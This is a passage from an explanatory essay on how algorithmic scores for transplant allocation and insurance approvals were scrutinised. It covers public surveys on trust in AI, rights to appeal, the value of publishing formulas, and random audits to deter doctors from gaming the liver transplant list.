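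The kidney result seems to support black boxes even for rationing, but it leaves open what such a system should predict, since the organisers told the jurors only how accurate each one was. Even if the liver score predicted five-year survival perfectly, it could still give too little weight to the decades that younger patients stand to gain. The jurors were not asked to choose between need, utility and benefit, a question that citizens are better placed to answer than statisticians.

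Surveys suggest that people also care about who is in charge. In a 2021 Danish experiment, about 1,000 people chose between hypothetical hospitals that used AI. The factor that most affected their choices was whether a doctor kept final responsibility, followed by whether the AI's advice could be explained and whether anyone had tested it for discrimination. A UK survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. That survey covered AI in general, so it doesn't show how people would trade accuracy against explanation in a transplant scheme.

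### What made scrutiny work

Critics were most effective when they could point to results. The cancer fault in the liver score was hard to dispute once records showed that patients with cancer hardly ever got offers. Texas's approval rates gave critics of WISeR similar evidence. Such data have to be broken down by group, because the liver scheme reduced deaths at first while younger patients waited longer.

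Critics also need a recognised right to object. Anyone could comment on the US kidney proposals. Meredith couldn't appeal against her score, so she had to go to a newspaper. Patients insured by UnitedHealth could appeal, but if the lawsuit's figures are right, hardly any did. Individual appeals by sick and elderly people won't reveal a pattern unless someone collects the results.

The kidney and liver schemes differed most clearly in what happened after an objection. British planners received an accurate warning in 2015 and carried on. A duty to answer objections in writing by a fixed date, with an estimate of the effect on each age group, might have forced them to confront the problem before launch. Courts and public-records laws impose such duties, but with limits. EFF obtained WISeR records within nine months, without having to find an injured patient, because a public agency held them.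 The same law gave nobody a right to UnitedHealth's files, because UnitedHealth is a private company.

The 2015 patient group could find the liver score's main fault without the formula, just by knowing that the score counted only five years of survival. Narayanan and colleagues think that public documents focus too much on the list of a model's inputs and too little on what it predicts. People can also read a formula for decades without changing it, as happened with the race term in the kidney-function equation.

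Publishing the formula still helps. Harrison's team used it to build the calculator with which Meredith checked her own case, and researchers can use it to test invented patients and alternative rules before anyone is harmed. PSC Support believes no appeal can work unless the score is visible, which seems right, because patients can't contest a ranking they have never seen. The owner of a secret model could offer much of this by letting outsiders run it on any data they choose, but the outsiders would have to trust that it was the same version the hospitals used.

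Random checks of doctors' entries against laboratory records would deter cheating better than keeping the formula secret, and patients could still see how the list ranks them. One argument for secrecy is that people will game a formula they can read. In 2012 German investigators found that doctors had falsified records to move their own patients up the liver transplant list. But doctors who fill in the same form every week can often work out which entries matter, even without the weights.
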